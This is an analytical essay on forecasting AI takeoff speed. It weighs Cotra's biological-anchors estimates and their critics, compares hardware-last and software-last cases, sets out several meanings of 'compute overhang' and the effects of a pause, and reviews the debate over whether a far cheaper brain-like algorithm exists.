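According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's larger mistake was underestimating how quickly algorithms would improve. She expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, relying mainly on one study of image recognition, and said she had spent the least time on this part. The retrospective uses Epoch AI's later estimate that algorithms became about three times as efficient each year.

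This changes the estimate of today's requirement as well as the date. At 30% a year, a requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in 2020 falls to about 6 × 10³³ by 2026. At a factor of three a year, it falls to about 4 × 10³¹, more than a hundred times lower. Even at this faster rate, the middle of Cotra's distribution is still thousands to tens of thousands of times higher than the 5 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP available to developers in 2026. That gap is much smaller than the millionfold shortage the argument uses as its example of slow progress.

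The factor of three comes from tasks that AI systems already do, so it may not apply to everything. The compute needed for some ability they still lack might fall more slowly.

### Whether biology is any guide

Yudkowsky rejected the method altogether in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that brains and computer programs can use their resources in completely different ways, so engineers can't work out how many operations a different design will need from the number in a child's brain or in half a billion years of evolution. He also expected somebody to find a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant, just as people were building aeroplanes by 1920 that no amount of effort could have produced with the knowledge of 1900.

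One of his examples, which Scott Alexander discusses in his review *Biological Anchors*, is the board game Go. If better algorithms steadily halved the compute needed every two to three years, programmers with the knowledge of 2006 should have been able to build a professional-level Go program with only 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, which beat a top professional in 2016. But in 2006 researchers were only starting to publish ways of getting deep neural networks to train at all, and more computers would not have made up for what they didn't know.

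The example is persuasive for periods when a field changes its methods, but it has been less relevant since 2020 because AI methods have stayed broadly the same. The retrospective finds that AI progress has mostly followed predictable trends in compute and efficiency, and that no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky expected had appeared by early 2026. But it credits him for arguing that AI would probably arrive before 2050, whether through faster progress with existing methods or through new ones.

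Alexander replies to critics of the method that uncertainty isn't a reason to ignore a forecast, since the truth could as easily be worse than the forecast as better. He treats such estimates as small pieces of evidence that turn near-total ignorance into partial ignorance. Someone who throws out the anchors would still have to assign probabilities, but with less information.

Yudkowsky's objection also barely weakens the first premise of the takeoff argument. If biological quantities are a poor guide, the compute requirement is even more uncertain than Cotra thought. Most of the extra uncertainty is on the low side, because evolution produced human intelligence by blind trial and error, and engineers who understand what they are looking for should need less compute. The compute evolution used is therefore a rough upper limit, even for people who think the other anchors are worthless, though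 the compute used in a lifetime of human learning isn't a lower limit in the same way.

### The case for a much higher requirement

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimate the brain's computation at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, about five orders of magnitude above the usual figure. They argue that Cotra's and Carlsmith's estimates are far too low.

They attribute three of the five orders of magnitude to the complexity of neurons. A synapse contains hundreds of proteins, which they think would be unnecessary if it only stored a single number. They also cite an experiment by Beniaguev and colleagues, who needed a network of about 1,000 artificial neurons to reproduce the signals of one real neuron. The other two come from timing. A neuron fires about once a second but could fire 100 times, and determining that it shouldn't fire also takes computation.

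For training, they accept Cotra's lowest anchor, since people learn from one lifetime of experience. Thirty years at 10²¹ FLOP/s gives about 10³⁰ FLOP. They doubt that evolution adds much, because a genome of a few billion bits is too small to hold the results of so much computation. A second calculation starts from the chip company Cerebras's estimate of 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a "human-scale" model. They multiply this by 1,000 for complex neurons, by 10,000 for the amount of data people take in, and by 10 to remove an assumed efficiency gain they don't believe in. They consider the result, 8 × 10³⁴ FLOP, closer to the truth.

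Their estimate of the brain's compute is high, but they assume a shorter period of training, which partly offsets it. Their range for training compute, 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP, lies mostly in the lower half of Cotra's.

Paul Christiano criticised the neuron argument. He wrote that if a real neuron does millions of times as much useful computation as an artificial one, AI should be hopelessly far behind animals. GPT-3 should behave like a brain with about 1,000 neurons, and matching human vision should take millions of times more compute than anyone has ever used. Yet, he argued, programs already equal people on many measurable visual tasks, and small networks control robots about as competently as insects control their bodies. He also questioned the inference from proteins to computation, because a synapse has to grow, repair itself and survive as well as compute.

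Sanders replied that he and his co-author didn't hold several of these views. They don't think AI has to imitate neurons precisely, and they agree that it already beats people at some tasks. They use the brain only as a starting point, and they give an 80% chance that human-level AI needs between 1/10,000 and 10,000 times the brain's computation.

This reply weakens their own case. When the range around the brain's compute spans eight orders of magnitude, the success of small networks is better evidence than the complexity of neurons about where in the range the answer lies, and there is now more of that evidence. Running one system at 10²⁰ FLOP/s would take 50,000 H100 chips at full speed, so OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 could have run 34 of them. Yet the company serves many millions of people with the same chips. Its models can't do everything a person can, but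 much of what they do was skilled human work a few years ago.

### What the models of 2025 and 2026 change

Large training runs test the lowest estimates. Cotra cut off her distribution at 10²³ FLOP because no run of that size had produced a transformative model. Since then, xAI has trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and informal guesses for the largest models of 2026 are around 10²⁷. With algorithms improving threefold a year for six years, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP is equivalent to one 729 times as large with 2020 algorithms, or almost 10³⁰ FLOP. That is above the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor, which was 10²⁸. The two to five years she allowed for researchers to find suitable designs have also passed.

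A training run that doesn't produce human-level AI doesn't prove that more compute is needed, because it tests only one combination of data and methods. Better training data might produce a more capable model with the same compute. Cotra's gradual reduction in probability is therefore more sensible than a sharp cut just below the largest run. But many companies, seeking enormous profits, have tried many combinations at 10²⁵ FLOP and above, so a requirement far below that now looks very unlikely for known algorithms.

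*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that the short-horizon anchor is ruled out too, since AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and human-level AI hasn't arrived. That conclusion seems premature. The horizon in Cotra's model is how long a system has to wait for feedback during training, not the length of the tasks it can do afterwards. Her median for that anchor was also 10³² FLOP, and developers are about two orders of magnitude short of that.

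The same models are evidence against the highest estimates. By Cotra's figures, Grok 4's training run used about as much computation as 500 human lifetimes, or less than one minute of evolution. She made a similar comparison in 2020 for AlphaStar, which had used less than a second of evolution's computation and could already do much more than the first jellyfish-like animals. Models of Grok 4's size now complete software tasks that take people hours. If human-level AI needed 10⁴¹ FLOP, this much ability from such a small fraction of that would be surprising.

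The two kinds of evidence can be combined using the earlier example, in which probability is spread evenly across the orders of magnitude from 10²⁷ to 10⁴² effective FLOP and supply is 10³⁰. The failed attempts rule out the three lowest orders of magnitude, leaving twelve with a probability of 1/12, or about 8%, each. Suppose results as strong as today's are five times as likely if the requirement is within six orders of magnitude of supply as if it is further away. The probability that it is within six orders then rises from 50% to 83%, or about 14% for each of the six.

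| Requirement compared with supply | Before any evidence | After the failed attempts | After the strong results as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below supply | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Up to 10 times supply | 7% | 8% | 14% |
| 10 to 1,000,000 times supply | 33% | 42% | 69% |
| More than 1,000,000 times supply | 40% | 50% | 17% |

The factor of five is invented, but changing it has little effect on the result. With a factor of two, the chance that the requirement is within ten times supply is 11%, and with a factor of twenty it is 16%. In the original example, the chance of a match within a factor of ten in either direction was 13%, so the evidence has hardly changed the probability of a near match now. It has removed most of the case for a requirement far below supply, at least with known algorithms, and much of the case for one very far above it.

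The evidence from strong results is the less certain of the two. Today's models learn from a huge amount of human writing, which may let them acquire many skills with little compute, while others, such as learning a new job over several months, still require a lot. A forecaster who believes this would use a factor smaller than five and keep more probability on the high estimates.

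## When hardware comes last and when software comes last

The argument for a mismatch depends on comparing the requirement with supply on a single date, but supply keeps rising and the requirement keeps falling. If the requirement starts out above supply and both change smoothly, they have to meet eventually. The first human-level system appears when they meet, so a forecaster should expect it to take about as much compute as the leading project can obtain, even though a near match is unlikely on a date she picks in advance.

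Similarly, when a bath is filling, the water probably isn't within a centimetre of the rim at a random moment, but it is always at the rim when it starts to spill over.

### A smooth meeting

Suppose human-level AI needs a million times as much compute as a leading project has, a gap of six orders of magnitude. Supply grows fivefold each year and better algorithms cut the requirement to a third, which are round numbers near recent estimates. The gap then shrinks by a factor of 5 × 3 = 15 each year, or 1.18 orders, and closes in

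6 / 1.18 ≈ 5.1 years.

On that day the project has exactly what it needs and nothing left over.

If effective supply rises fifteenfold a year, it takes 12.8 years to cross the 15 orders of magnitude in the forecaster's range from the earlier example. It is within a factor of ten of the requirement for 1.7 of those years, or 13% of the time, which is the chance of a match given in that example. So 13% is a reasonable estimate of the chance of a match on a random date in that period, but it is wrong for the date when human-level AI arrives.

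In practice the match would be rough, because the compute used in developers' largest training runs grows in steps. If a developer starts one such run a year, each has 15 times the effective compute of the one before, so the first to pass the requirement could exceed it by up to 15 times. The top of that range is just outside the narrow window.

Even if the project has only just enough compute for human-level AI when it arrives, a lot can change afterwards. At the same rates, the project has 15 times the effective compute that human-level AI needs after one year, and 225 times after two. That is fast by most standards, but people would have months to react to each step.

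All this depends on smooth change. It doesn't hold if the discovery of a far better algorithm suddenly lowers the compute requirement, or if no amount of compute is enough until somebody discovers such an algorithm.

### Shulman and Sandberg's two cases

The best-known account of how takeoff depends on whether hardware or software comes last is *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), a short conference paper by Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), and Anders Sandberg of Oxford University. "Singularity" was then a common word for the upheaval that smarter-than-human AI would bring. The paper starts from an argument that Moravec and others had used to predict AI within decades. In that argument, computers as powerful as a brain will soon be cheap, and programmers will then probably work out the software within about twenty years, so human-level AI should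 arrive before 2060.

Sandberg (2010) finds the hardware forecast plausible in *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary of their talk on the paper. Critics usually attack the second step, because people could have a fast computer without knowing how to program a mind.

Shulman and Sandberg therefore looked at how much AI had benefited from better hardware, and in many fields they found only a weak link. Faster computers had brought impressive gains in chess, computer vision and text processing, but software improvements often seemed to bring larger jumps. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. Shulman and Sandberg suspected that progress depended on rare insights and on experiments that researchers can only do one after another. If so, 10,000 people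 working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten.

Once the first human-level AI exists, more hardware makes it more effective, since it can run faster, think better or work as more copies. The speed of takeoff therefore depends on how much hardware is available at that moment.

If hardware comes last, researchers already know what to build and are waiting for a big enough computer. The first project to succeed will be working at the limit of its budget, perhaps on a future equivalent of Google's servers. It will have little computing power left to run extra copies of the AI, so takeoff will begin at the pace of hardware growth. In 2010 that meant Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years.

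If software comes last, hardware will have kept improving long after it became good enough. When researchers finally find the right program, they can immediately run many copies of it, or a very fast or very large version, so takeoff can be sharp. Salamon (2011), also at the Singularity Institute, similarly argued that if software is the bottleneck, as she said most AI researchers suspected, the first human-level AI may be able to think much faster than people from the start.

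So optimists about software should expect human-level AI early, with a takeoff that begins at the pace hardware improves, while pessimists should expect it late, with a very sharp takeoff. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth.

A late, sharp takeoff worried him. After decades of disappointing results, few institutions would be ready for a breakthrough, and whoever made it would be tempted to cut corners on safety to stay ahead. He considered speeding up software research now or slowing the growth of hardware, but doubted either was practical.

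Their evidence about hardware is outdated. Since 2020, AI progress has mostly followed trends in compute and algorithmic efficiency, which suggests that hardware will come last if existing methods keep working. But the reasoning about the two cases doesn't depend on which of them is true.

Even when hardware comes last, a project can have enough to run many copies of its system. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares note in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that if training is the bottleneck, the end of training frees a large amount of hardware for running the system. This is true even if the project has no hardware to spare for a larger training run.

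### Which technology is last in brain emulation

Robin Hanson has applied the same reasoning to whole brain emulation, in which engineers would scan a human brain in great detail and run a working copy on a computer. Emulation needs the scans, models of how brain cells behave, and big computers. If the cell models are ready last, Hanson expects a more disruptive transition, because the scans and computers would already be available.

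In the scenario Hanson described during his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, cost is the main obstacle, so the transition is more gradual. Dozens of groups try to build an emulation once a project with a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars. The first emulation may be too expensive to replace any human worker, so its makers look for ways to simplify it. Hanson expects them to find several orders of magnitude of savings easily and then to struggle to find more. Sales begin when an emulation costs less than the wages of some profession. He doubts that the leading project would be much more than a year ahead of the others.

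Shulman replied that the leader could buy up much of the world's existing hardware and run copies at high speed to improve the emulations further. The same objection applies to ordinary AI. OpenAI has only an estimated 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute, so a developer in its position could in principle get seven to ten times as much from existing chips. Its rivals might refuse to sell, but a developer with a working human-level system could raise the money much more easily.

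Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 random scenarios. For each one he drew how closely a simulation has to copy the brain, a computing budget between a million and a billion dollars, a future path for the price of computing power, and dates for success in scanning and neuroscience. In each scenario, emulation arrives when the last of the three requirements (computing power, scanning and neuroscience) is met.

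Computing power came last in 56% of the scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. These shares depend heavily on the inputs. When Sandberg used an older set of data on computer prices, neuroscience came last in 51% and computing power in 32%.

Sandberg measured the surplus by how many emulations a million dollars could run when the first one arrives. If hardware comes last, the number is between 0.001 and 1 by definition, because the project can only just afford one. If scanning or neuroscience comes last, it can be enormous. At least half of the scenarios stay below 1,000, but a quarter reach several billion and a tenth reach about 10¹⁶. The most extreme cases combine a brain that turns out to be simple with a very late breakthrough, and Sandberg wasn't sure how seriously to take them. He based many of the inputs on his own guesses.

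The amount of warning also differs. If hardware comes last, researchers can emulate smaller animals first, so everybody can see that the method works and only needs scale. If a breakthrough in neuroscience comes last, it might follow a long period in which most people had stopped paying attention.

In Sandberg's model, scenarios in which hardware comes last tend to happen later than the others, which fits poorly with the claim that takeoff can't be both late and smooth. They happen later partly because he assumed that serious research on scanning would start within 30 years, but the result still shows that the claim depends on enough hardware existing fairly soon. Someone who thinks human-level AI needs a huge amount of compute, and that growth in compute will slow down, can consistently expect a late and smooth takeoff, because slower growth both delays human-level AI and prevents a surplus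 of compute from building up.

### The surplus that a discovery leaves

In the smooth example, ordinary progress closes 2.35 of the six orders of magnitude in the first two years, so 3.65 remain. Suppose somebody then discovers an algorithm that cuts the requirement by six orders at once. The cut is larger than the remaining gap, and the difference is the surplus:

6 − 3.65 = 2.35 orders, or about 225 times.

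The project now has about 225 times as much compute as human-level AI needs. In general, with everything in orders of magnitude,

surplus = cut in the requirement − remaining gap.

If the result is negative, there is no surplus yet, and ordinary progress has to close the rest of the gap. The table shows the result for discoveries of different sizes in year 2 and in year 4, when only 1.3 orders of magnitude remain.

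| Cut in the requirement | Discovery in year 2 | Discovery in year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | No surplus, arrival after 5.1 years | No surplus, arrival after 5.1 years |
| 1 order | No surplus, arrival after 4.3 years | No surplus, arrival after 4.3 years |
| 3 orders | No surplus, arrival after 2.6 years | About 50 times |
| 4 orders | About 2 times | About 500 times |
| 6 orders | About 225 times | About 50,000 times |

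A small discovery only brings forward the date when available compute reaches the amount needed. Even a thousandfold improvement in year 2 leaves no surplus, because the gap is still larger than that. The same improvement two years later leaves fifty times as much compute as necessary. As Shulman and Sandberg's argument implies, a late discovery therefore has a more abrupt effect than an early one of the same size.

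At these rates, a 225-fold surplus equals two years of ordinary progress arriving all at once. If effective compute instead doubled every two years, as transistor counts did under Moore's law, the same surplus would equal almost sixteen years of progress. So a given surplus makes less difference when compute is growing faster.

If known methods would eventually have reached human level, the surplus can't exceed the factor by which the discovery reduces the compute needed. That limit doesn't apply if known methods would never have got there. In the purest form of Shulman and Sandberg's software-last case, the leading project might first have had enough compute for the right algorithm ten years ago, but nobody finds the algorithm until today. With supply growing fivefold each year, the project now has almost ten million times the compute it needs.

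The conclusion therefore depends on how likely a very large discovery is, because the smooth example already includes frequent two- or threefold improvements by many different researchers.

### Why developers seldom leave hardware unused

A surplus of hardware can build up only if developers don't already have a good use for it. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, discusses the idea that AI might leap ahead simply by running on more hardware, as humans perhaps overtook other apes because of their larger brains. The objection is that if more hardware helped that much, developers would have added it earlier, and would already be using enormous amounts by the time their systems reached any given level.

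AI Impacts makes a similar point about copying. Once someone has written a program, a million computers can soon be running it, but the program usually replaces a slightly worse one. A new audio player, for instance, can spread to many machines with little effect, since they already have one. If human-level AI appeared today with no close predecessors, it would spread quickly to a lot of hardware and have an enormous effect. But the main surprise would be the jump in the software's quality, which copying makes more important but doesn't cause.

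The objection depends on developers being able to see that extra hardware is worth buying. Before anyone has the right algorithm, a million extra chips may bring almost no improvement, so it is sensible not to buy them for AI. People still buy chips for other purposes, such as video games. When someone finds the algorithm, all of this hardware suddenly has a valuable new use. AI Impacts accepts this exception, though it thinks the case for a single decisive algorithm is weak.

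Chess illustrates both cases. IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang*, the modern chess program Stockfish reaches the same playing strength on a desktop processor from 1994. So a desktop computer could have played as well three years before Deep Blue's victory, if anybody had known how to program it.

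However, this surplus is visible only in hindsight, and it didn't cause a sudden leap. The first program to beat the champion ran on a supercomputer, as one would expect if hardware came last. Better algorithms arrived over the following years, including a jump in 2007 that AI Impacts puts at slightly more than five years of earlier progress. For a much more efficient algorithm to cause a sharp takeoff, therefore, someone has to find it before less efficient methods reach the same level, and find most of the improvement at once.

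### What people mean by "overhang"

Some disagreements about overhang arise because people use the word to mean different things. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a forum post, recommends avoiding the term or defining it whenever it is used. Its author asked some friends what it meant, and the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post argues that this definition isn't useful, because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good algorithms. A claim that there is enough hardware only makes sense for a given level of algorithms.

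The author prefers to define overhang as the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. By that definition there is a modest overhang in 2026, because the high estimate of available compute is about twenty times what was used to train Grok 4.

A commenter on the post pointed out that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* discusses a hardware overhang in connection with what happens after someone has built human-level AI, whereas Christiano thinks of takeoff as starting earlier. The commenter therefore suggested separate terms for overhangs before and after human-level AI. Someone commenting on the AI Impacts blog mentioned another meaning of "hardware overhang" that used to be more common, that running a system takes little compute compared with training it.

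| Meaning | What it compares | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Enough hardware exists | Today's hardware with what the best possible algorithm would need | None until somebody finds that algorithm |
| Room to scale up | The largest training run so far with the largest that a developer could soon do | A jump in ability with known methods |
| Undiscovered algorithm | Supply with what an algorithm within researchers' reach would need | Human-level AI arrives suddenly, with compute to spare |
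| Cheap running | Compute for training with compute for running | Many copies as soon as training ends |
| Room to improve after arrival | The first human-level system with better ones that the same hardware could support | Rapid progress without new chips |
| Pause | Compute available after a pause with compute in use before it | Rapid catching up when the pause ends |

The argument that abundant computing power would lead to a very fast takeoff depends mainly on there being enough hardware for human-level AI before anyone discovers the algorithm. Other kinds of surplus computing power can exist even when the algorithm is already known. For example, a developer that spends everything it has on one training run can't scale up further, but it can still run many copies of the trained model afterwards, and those copies may find better algorithms for the same chips.

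### A surplus from a pause

Laws could also create a surplus. Suppose governments ban the training of more capable AI systems for five years and then lift the ban. If chips keep improving during the ban, developers can immediately train much larger systems than before. AI might quickly catch up with its earlier trend, and safety researchers would lose the chance to study the systems in between.

In the smooth example, human-level AI arrives after 5.1 years. If a two-year ban on new training runs starts at the end of year 4, while chips and algorithms continue to improve as before, the leading project has 11 times the effective compute it needs when the ban ends. Without the ban, it would have just as much by then, but society would already have had about eleven months of experience with the first human-level systems.

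The result changes if the ban also slows other progress. The gap shrinks by 4.7 orders of magnitude before the ban. If it closes at half its usual rate during the two years of the ban, it shrinks by another 1.2 orders, for a total of 5.9. Human-level AI is then still slightly out of reach when the ban ends, so there is no surplus.

Some people who worried about AI used to conclude that developers should advance as quickly as possible, so that the most capable systems would always need a large share of the world's hardware and no single breakthrough could suddenly produce thousands of them. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this as a reason for speed in 2023 but then rushed to build far more computing hardware, which Yudkowsky and Soares take as proof that it was an excuse. Building more hardware enlarges the surplus if software comes last. If hardware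 comes last, more hardware brings human-level AI closer without creating a surplus, and leaves less time to prepare.

Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the argument itself. An AI that needs much of the world's computing power might soon discover algorithms and chip designs that make a thousand faster AIs possible. They note that a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person runs on about as much power as a large light bulb, so there is plenty of room to improve efficiency. This repeats Yudkowsky's earlier point that self-improvement has high returns. They also doubt that a steady series of smarter AIs would teach people how to make them safe.

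Delay has benefits to weigh against any hardware surplus. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guesses that the risk of catastrophe from superintelligent AI starts at 50% and that each extra year of safety research would reduce it by about one percentage point. He also lists a hardware overhang as one factor that could increase the risk.

Other technologies offer little evidence that progress catches up rapidly after a pause. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023) searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which an outside event stopped progress while the technology's main input kept improving, and growth was then unusually fast. It found only one case that came close to fitting this pattern.

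The land speed record for cars stopped rising in 1939 because of the Second World War, during which engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get such engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, but they didn't quite return to the earlier trend before progress stopped again. Record attempts also had small budgets, and with more money at stake someone might have put a jet engine in a car much sooner.

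The graph for optical cables fits the expected pattern better, with a pause and then a rapid return to trend. But the pause had a technical cause. Most new generations of cable needed one major design change, while the fourth needed three at once. Another possible case, raised in a discussion of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies* on another forum, is the growth of the US navy between the world wars. But the other great powers' navies showed no similar pattern, and the size of a navy depends more on international politics than on technology.

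AI Impacts suggests several reasons why catching up is so rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974 American scientists paused experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and they resumed a year later under strict guidelines. A ban also scares off investors and leads talented people to choose other careers, and the people are slower to return than the money. Finally, the input may improve more slowly during a ban. AI is a major market for graphics chips and the only market for TPUs, which Google designs specifically for AI, so a ban would reduce the incentive to develop better chips. AI Impacts concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at about its earlier pace or slower.

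Very few of the several hundred graphs in the historical record contain a pause with an outside cause, which weakens the record as evidence. AI may also differ from most technologies. A reader replied on the AI Impacts blog that most technologies advance through research on the technology itself, which a pause stops. For AI the bottleneck might be compute, which the reader expects to keep getting cheaper whether or not frontier AI pauses. This is most plausible for a short pause, since chip factories already under construction would still open. During a long pause, chipmakers would lose some of their biggest customers and have less money to spend on better designs.

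## Whether a far cheaper algorithm is waiting to be found

Developers almost certainly don't have far more compute than human-level AI would need with known algorithms. They would have a large surplus only if someone found a new algorithm that cut the requirement by many orders of magnitude at once. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to learn what future AI might be like, makes the most detailed recent case for such an algorithm in his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1*. He guesses that it will arrive in 5 to 25 years. Once a system using it does anything impressive, he expects the system to become superintelligent (far better and faster than people at figuring things out in almost every field) within two years, and perhaps within a week. He also expects that tens of thousands of people would have enough hardware to train one.

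### What the cortex might prove

Byrnes thinks the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, more or less runs a single learning algorithm that starts from random settings and can learn anything from seeing to running a company. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. The plan for the whole brain has to fit into a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans used this brain to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which helped our ancestors on the African savannah. He concludes that a fairly simple general learning algorithm exists, and nobody knows how it works.

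Byrnes thinks large language models (LLMs) such as GPT-5 don't have it. Their ability comes almost entirely from imitating human text, which brings quick results but is little help near the limit of what people already know. A person who hears a baffling remark asks what it means, whereas a language model in training becomes more likely to produce the remark in the same context. Children who grow up without a grammatical language can invent one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did when they created their own sign language. He doesn't expect a language model trained without any grammatical text to do the same.

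As a test of general intelligence, he proposes founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. Very few individuals could pass this test, but groups of people do, without help from any other species. He believes language models never will, though he gives no argument for this, and he says the world will find out quite soon. If he is wrong and language models reach human level first, an algorithm found later that needs less compute can't determine how the first takeoff goes, though it could still speed up what follows.

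Some readers doubt that the cortex relies on a method AI researchers haven't found. One commenter cites the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning researchers have already worked out much of what the cortex does. The commenter adds that several rival network designs perform about as well as the transformer, the design behind most language models. This suggests that scale matters more than the choice of algorithm. Another reader replied that these designs might all share a weakness because they belong to the same general approach.

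The cortex is good evidence that the algorithm exists, but weak evidence about how hard it is to find. In his reply to the essay, Ryan Greenblatt points out that someone could explain the core of a modern language model in about 30 pages, yet researchers still took many years to develop it.

### Twenty watts and one gaming card

Byrnes guesses that the single gaming card he considers enough to run a human-level system could also train it from scratch. He puts the training compute at less than a thousandth of what developers used for language models in 2022. Since GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, this means at most 2 × 10²² FLOP. Ten H100 chips could do that in about six weeks at the average rate implied by the Grok 4 estimate. With a supply of 10²⁷ FLOP, the surplus would be

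10²⁷ / (2 × 10²²) = 50,000 times.

Epoch AI estimates the world's total AI computing power at about 20 million H100-equivalents, so there would already be enough chips to run at least 20 million copies.

Byrnes doesn't defend the figure in the essay. It rests on his opinions about what the brain computes, and the experts Carlsmith consulted disagreed widely about that. But Byrnes does give a reason not to extrapolate from language models. A 2020 study of how networks improve with scale found different curves for transformers and an older design, so a very different algorithm could have a very different curve.

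Yudkowsky and Soares point to a gap in energy use between the brain and AI, which is another argument that some algorithm could reach human-level AI with far less compute. Over the 32 years in Cotra's lifetime anchor, a brain running on 20 watts uses about 5,600 kilowatt-hours. Training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours, about 55,000 times as much, and Grok 4 still can't do everything a person can.

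But a new algorithm might not be able to close this gap on existing chips. By Cotra's figures, only a factor of about 500 comes from the number of operations. The other factor of about 110 comes from the energy used per operation, which depends on the hardware. If Byrnes's much lower figure is right, Grok 4 used 25,000 times as many operations as necessary, and the hardware accounts for only a factor of about two. So the brain is evidence that a mind can run on 20 watts, but converting that into FLOP requires already knowing how much the brain computes.

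*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* argues that biology is already close to the best possible energy efficiency. It estimates 30 years of brain activity at 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and claims that networks trained with this much compute capture much of human intelligence, though not all. On this view, there is less room for a new algorithm to reduce the compute needed. The brain also moves an estimated 10²³ to 10²⁵ bytes in and out of memory over those years, so an algorithm that needed little arithmetic could still run slowly on chips that can't move data fast enough. *Contra Yudkowsky on doom from foom 2* concludes from such limits that a very fast takeoff is possible but unlikely.

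### How wasteful the first version would be

Greenblatt agrees with Byrnes that AI could far surpass the human brain, but he expects any new approach to work badly at first. In his reply, he imagines an early version that needs 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime to match top experts, though it already beats them at some tasks. A developer would have to train it on a huge cluster. He expects somebody to use such a cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, and he expects this to happen more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

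The size of the surplus depends heavily on which estimate of the required compute is right. The table compares several possible requirements with a supply of 10²⁷ FLOP.

| What the first system needs | Training compute in FLOP | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess | 2 × 10²² | 50,000 times |
| Thirty years of brain activity, in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* | 10²³ to 10²⁵ | 100 to 10,000 times |
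| One lifetime, by Cotra's figures | 10²⁴ | 1,000 times |
| 1,000 times Byrnes's guess | 2 × 10²⁵ | 50 times |
| 1,000 lifetimes, by Cotra's figures | 10²⁷ | None |

With Cotra's figures, Greenblatt's early version needs about as much compute as a leading developer has. The new algorithm therefore produces a close match between the compute needed and the compute available, which is improbable according to the takeoff argument. Later improvements could still reduce the compute the system needs by a factor of 1,000, but they would take time, and people would anticipate them.

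Byrnes replies that nobody will care about the early versions. To attract money and attention, a new approach has to do things that language models can't, and he thinks this requires almost all the parts of the finished algorithm. He estimates that going from there to superintelligence takes 0 to 30 person-years of work. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario for the next few years, in which the same step takes millions of person-years. His analogy is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled player took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that took little more.

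He also asks what could hold progress back for years between these two points. More neurons, higher speed and many copies are all easy to add, so a gradual takeoff needs some other obstacle that is slow to remove but doesn't prevent impressive results, and he can't think of one. If researchers got stuck on a detail, they could look for the answer in some 100,000 papers on how the brain works.

Another commenter suggests that the brain's algorithm probably combines many separate innovations, because evolution works in small steps and each step usually has to be useful by itself. If there are 20 innovations and researchers have found only a few, the result might be a very expensive system, or one with the abilities of an unskilled worker. Finding the rest could take years. A third commenter objects that people who copy a finished machine don't repeat the steps of its invention. Someone who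 copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

Developers might also combine the new algorithm with imitation of human text. Greenblatt expects this to make early versions useful sooner and takeoff more gradual. Byrnes thinks the imitation would do harm, because a person who reflexively repeated whatever she heard would learn less. Greenblatt answers that language models do more than repeat, since training on miscellaneous computer code makes them better in many other contexts. Greenblatt's case seems stronger, because developers would try any combination that might make money, and only one has to work.

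Greenblatt thinks there is about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. This excludes cases in which the other groups are deliberately holding back. He gives about a 10% chance to a sudden jump worth at least two years of overall AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research. He equates two years of progress with about 400 times as much effective compute. A jump of that size would create a surplus of compute if the requirement was already close to the supply, but not if the requirement was still thousands of times higher than the supply.

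He also counts the enormous investment in AI as mild evidence against the basement scenario. People who expected gradual progress predicted such investment, while the basement scenario implies almost nothing about it. He thinks this should shift the odds by a factor of about two, which matters little to someone who was already very confident.

### Why nobody would have found it yet

An algorithm that could train a human-level mind on a gaming card would be worth a fortune, so it seems odd that nobody has found one. Byrnes concedes that people seldom miss a very profitable breakthrough for many years, but he gives some examples. Suitcases got wheels surprisingly late, and baseball's "torpedo bat", whose shape puts more wood where players hit the ball, became famous only in 2025. Nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize, and the proof could still turn out to be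 short. Statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple way to think about it.

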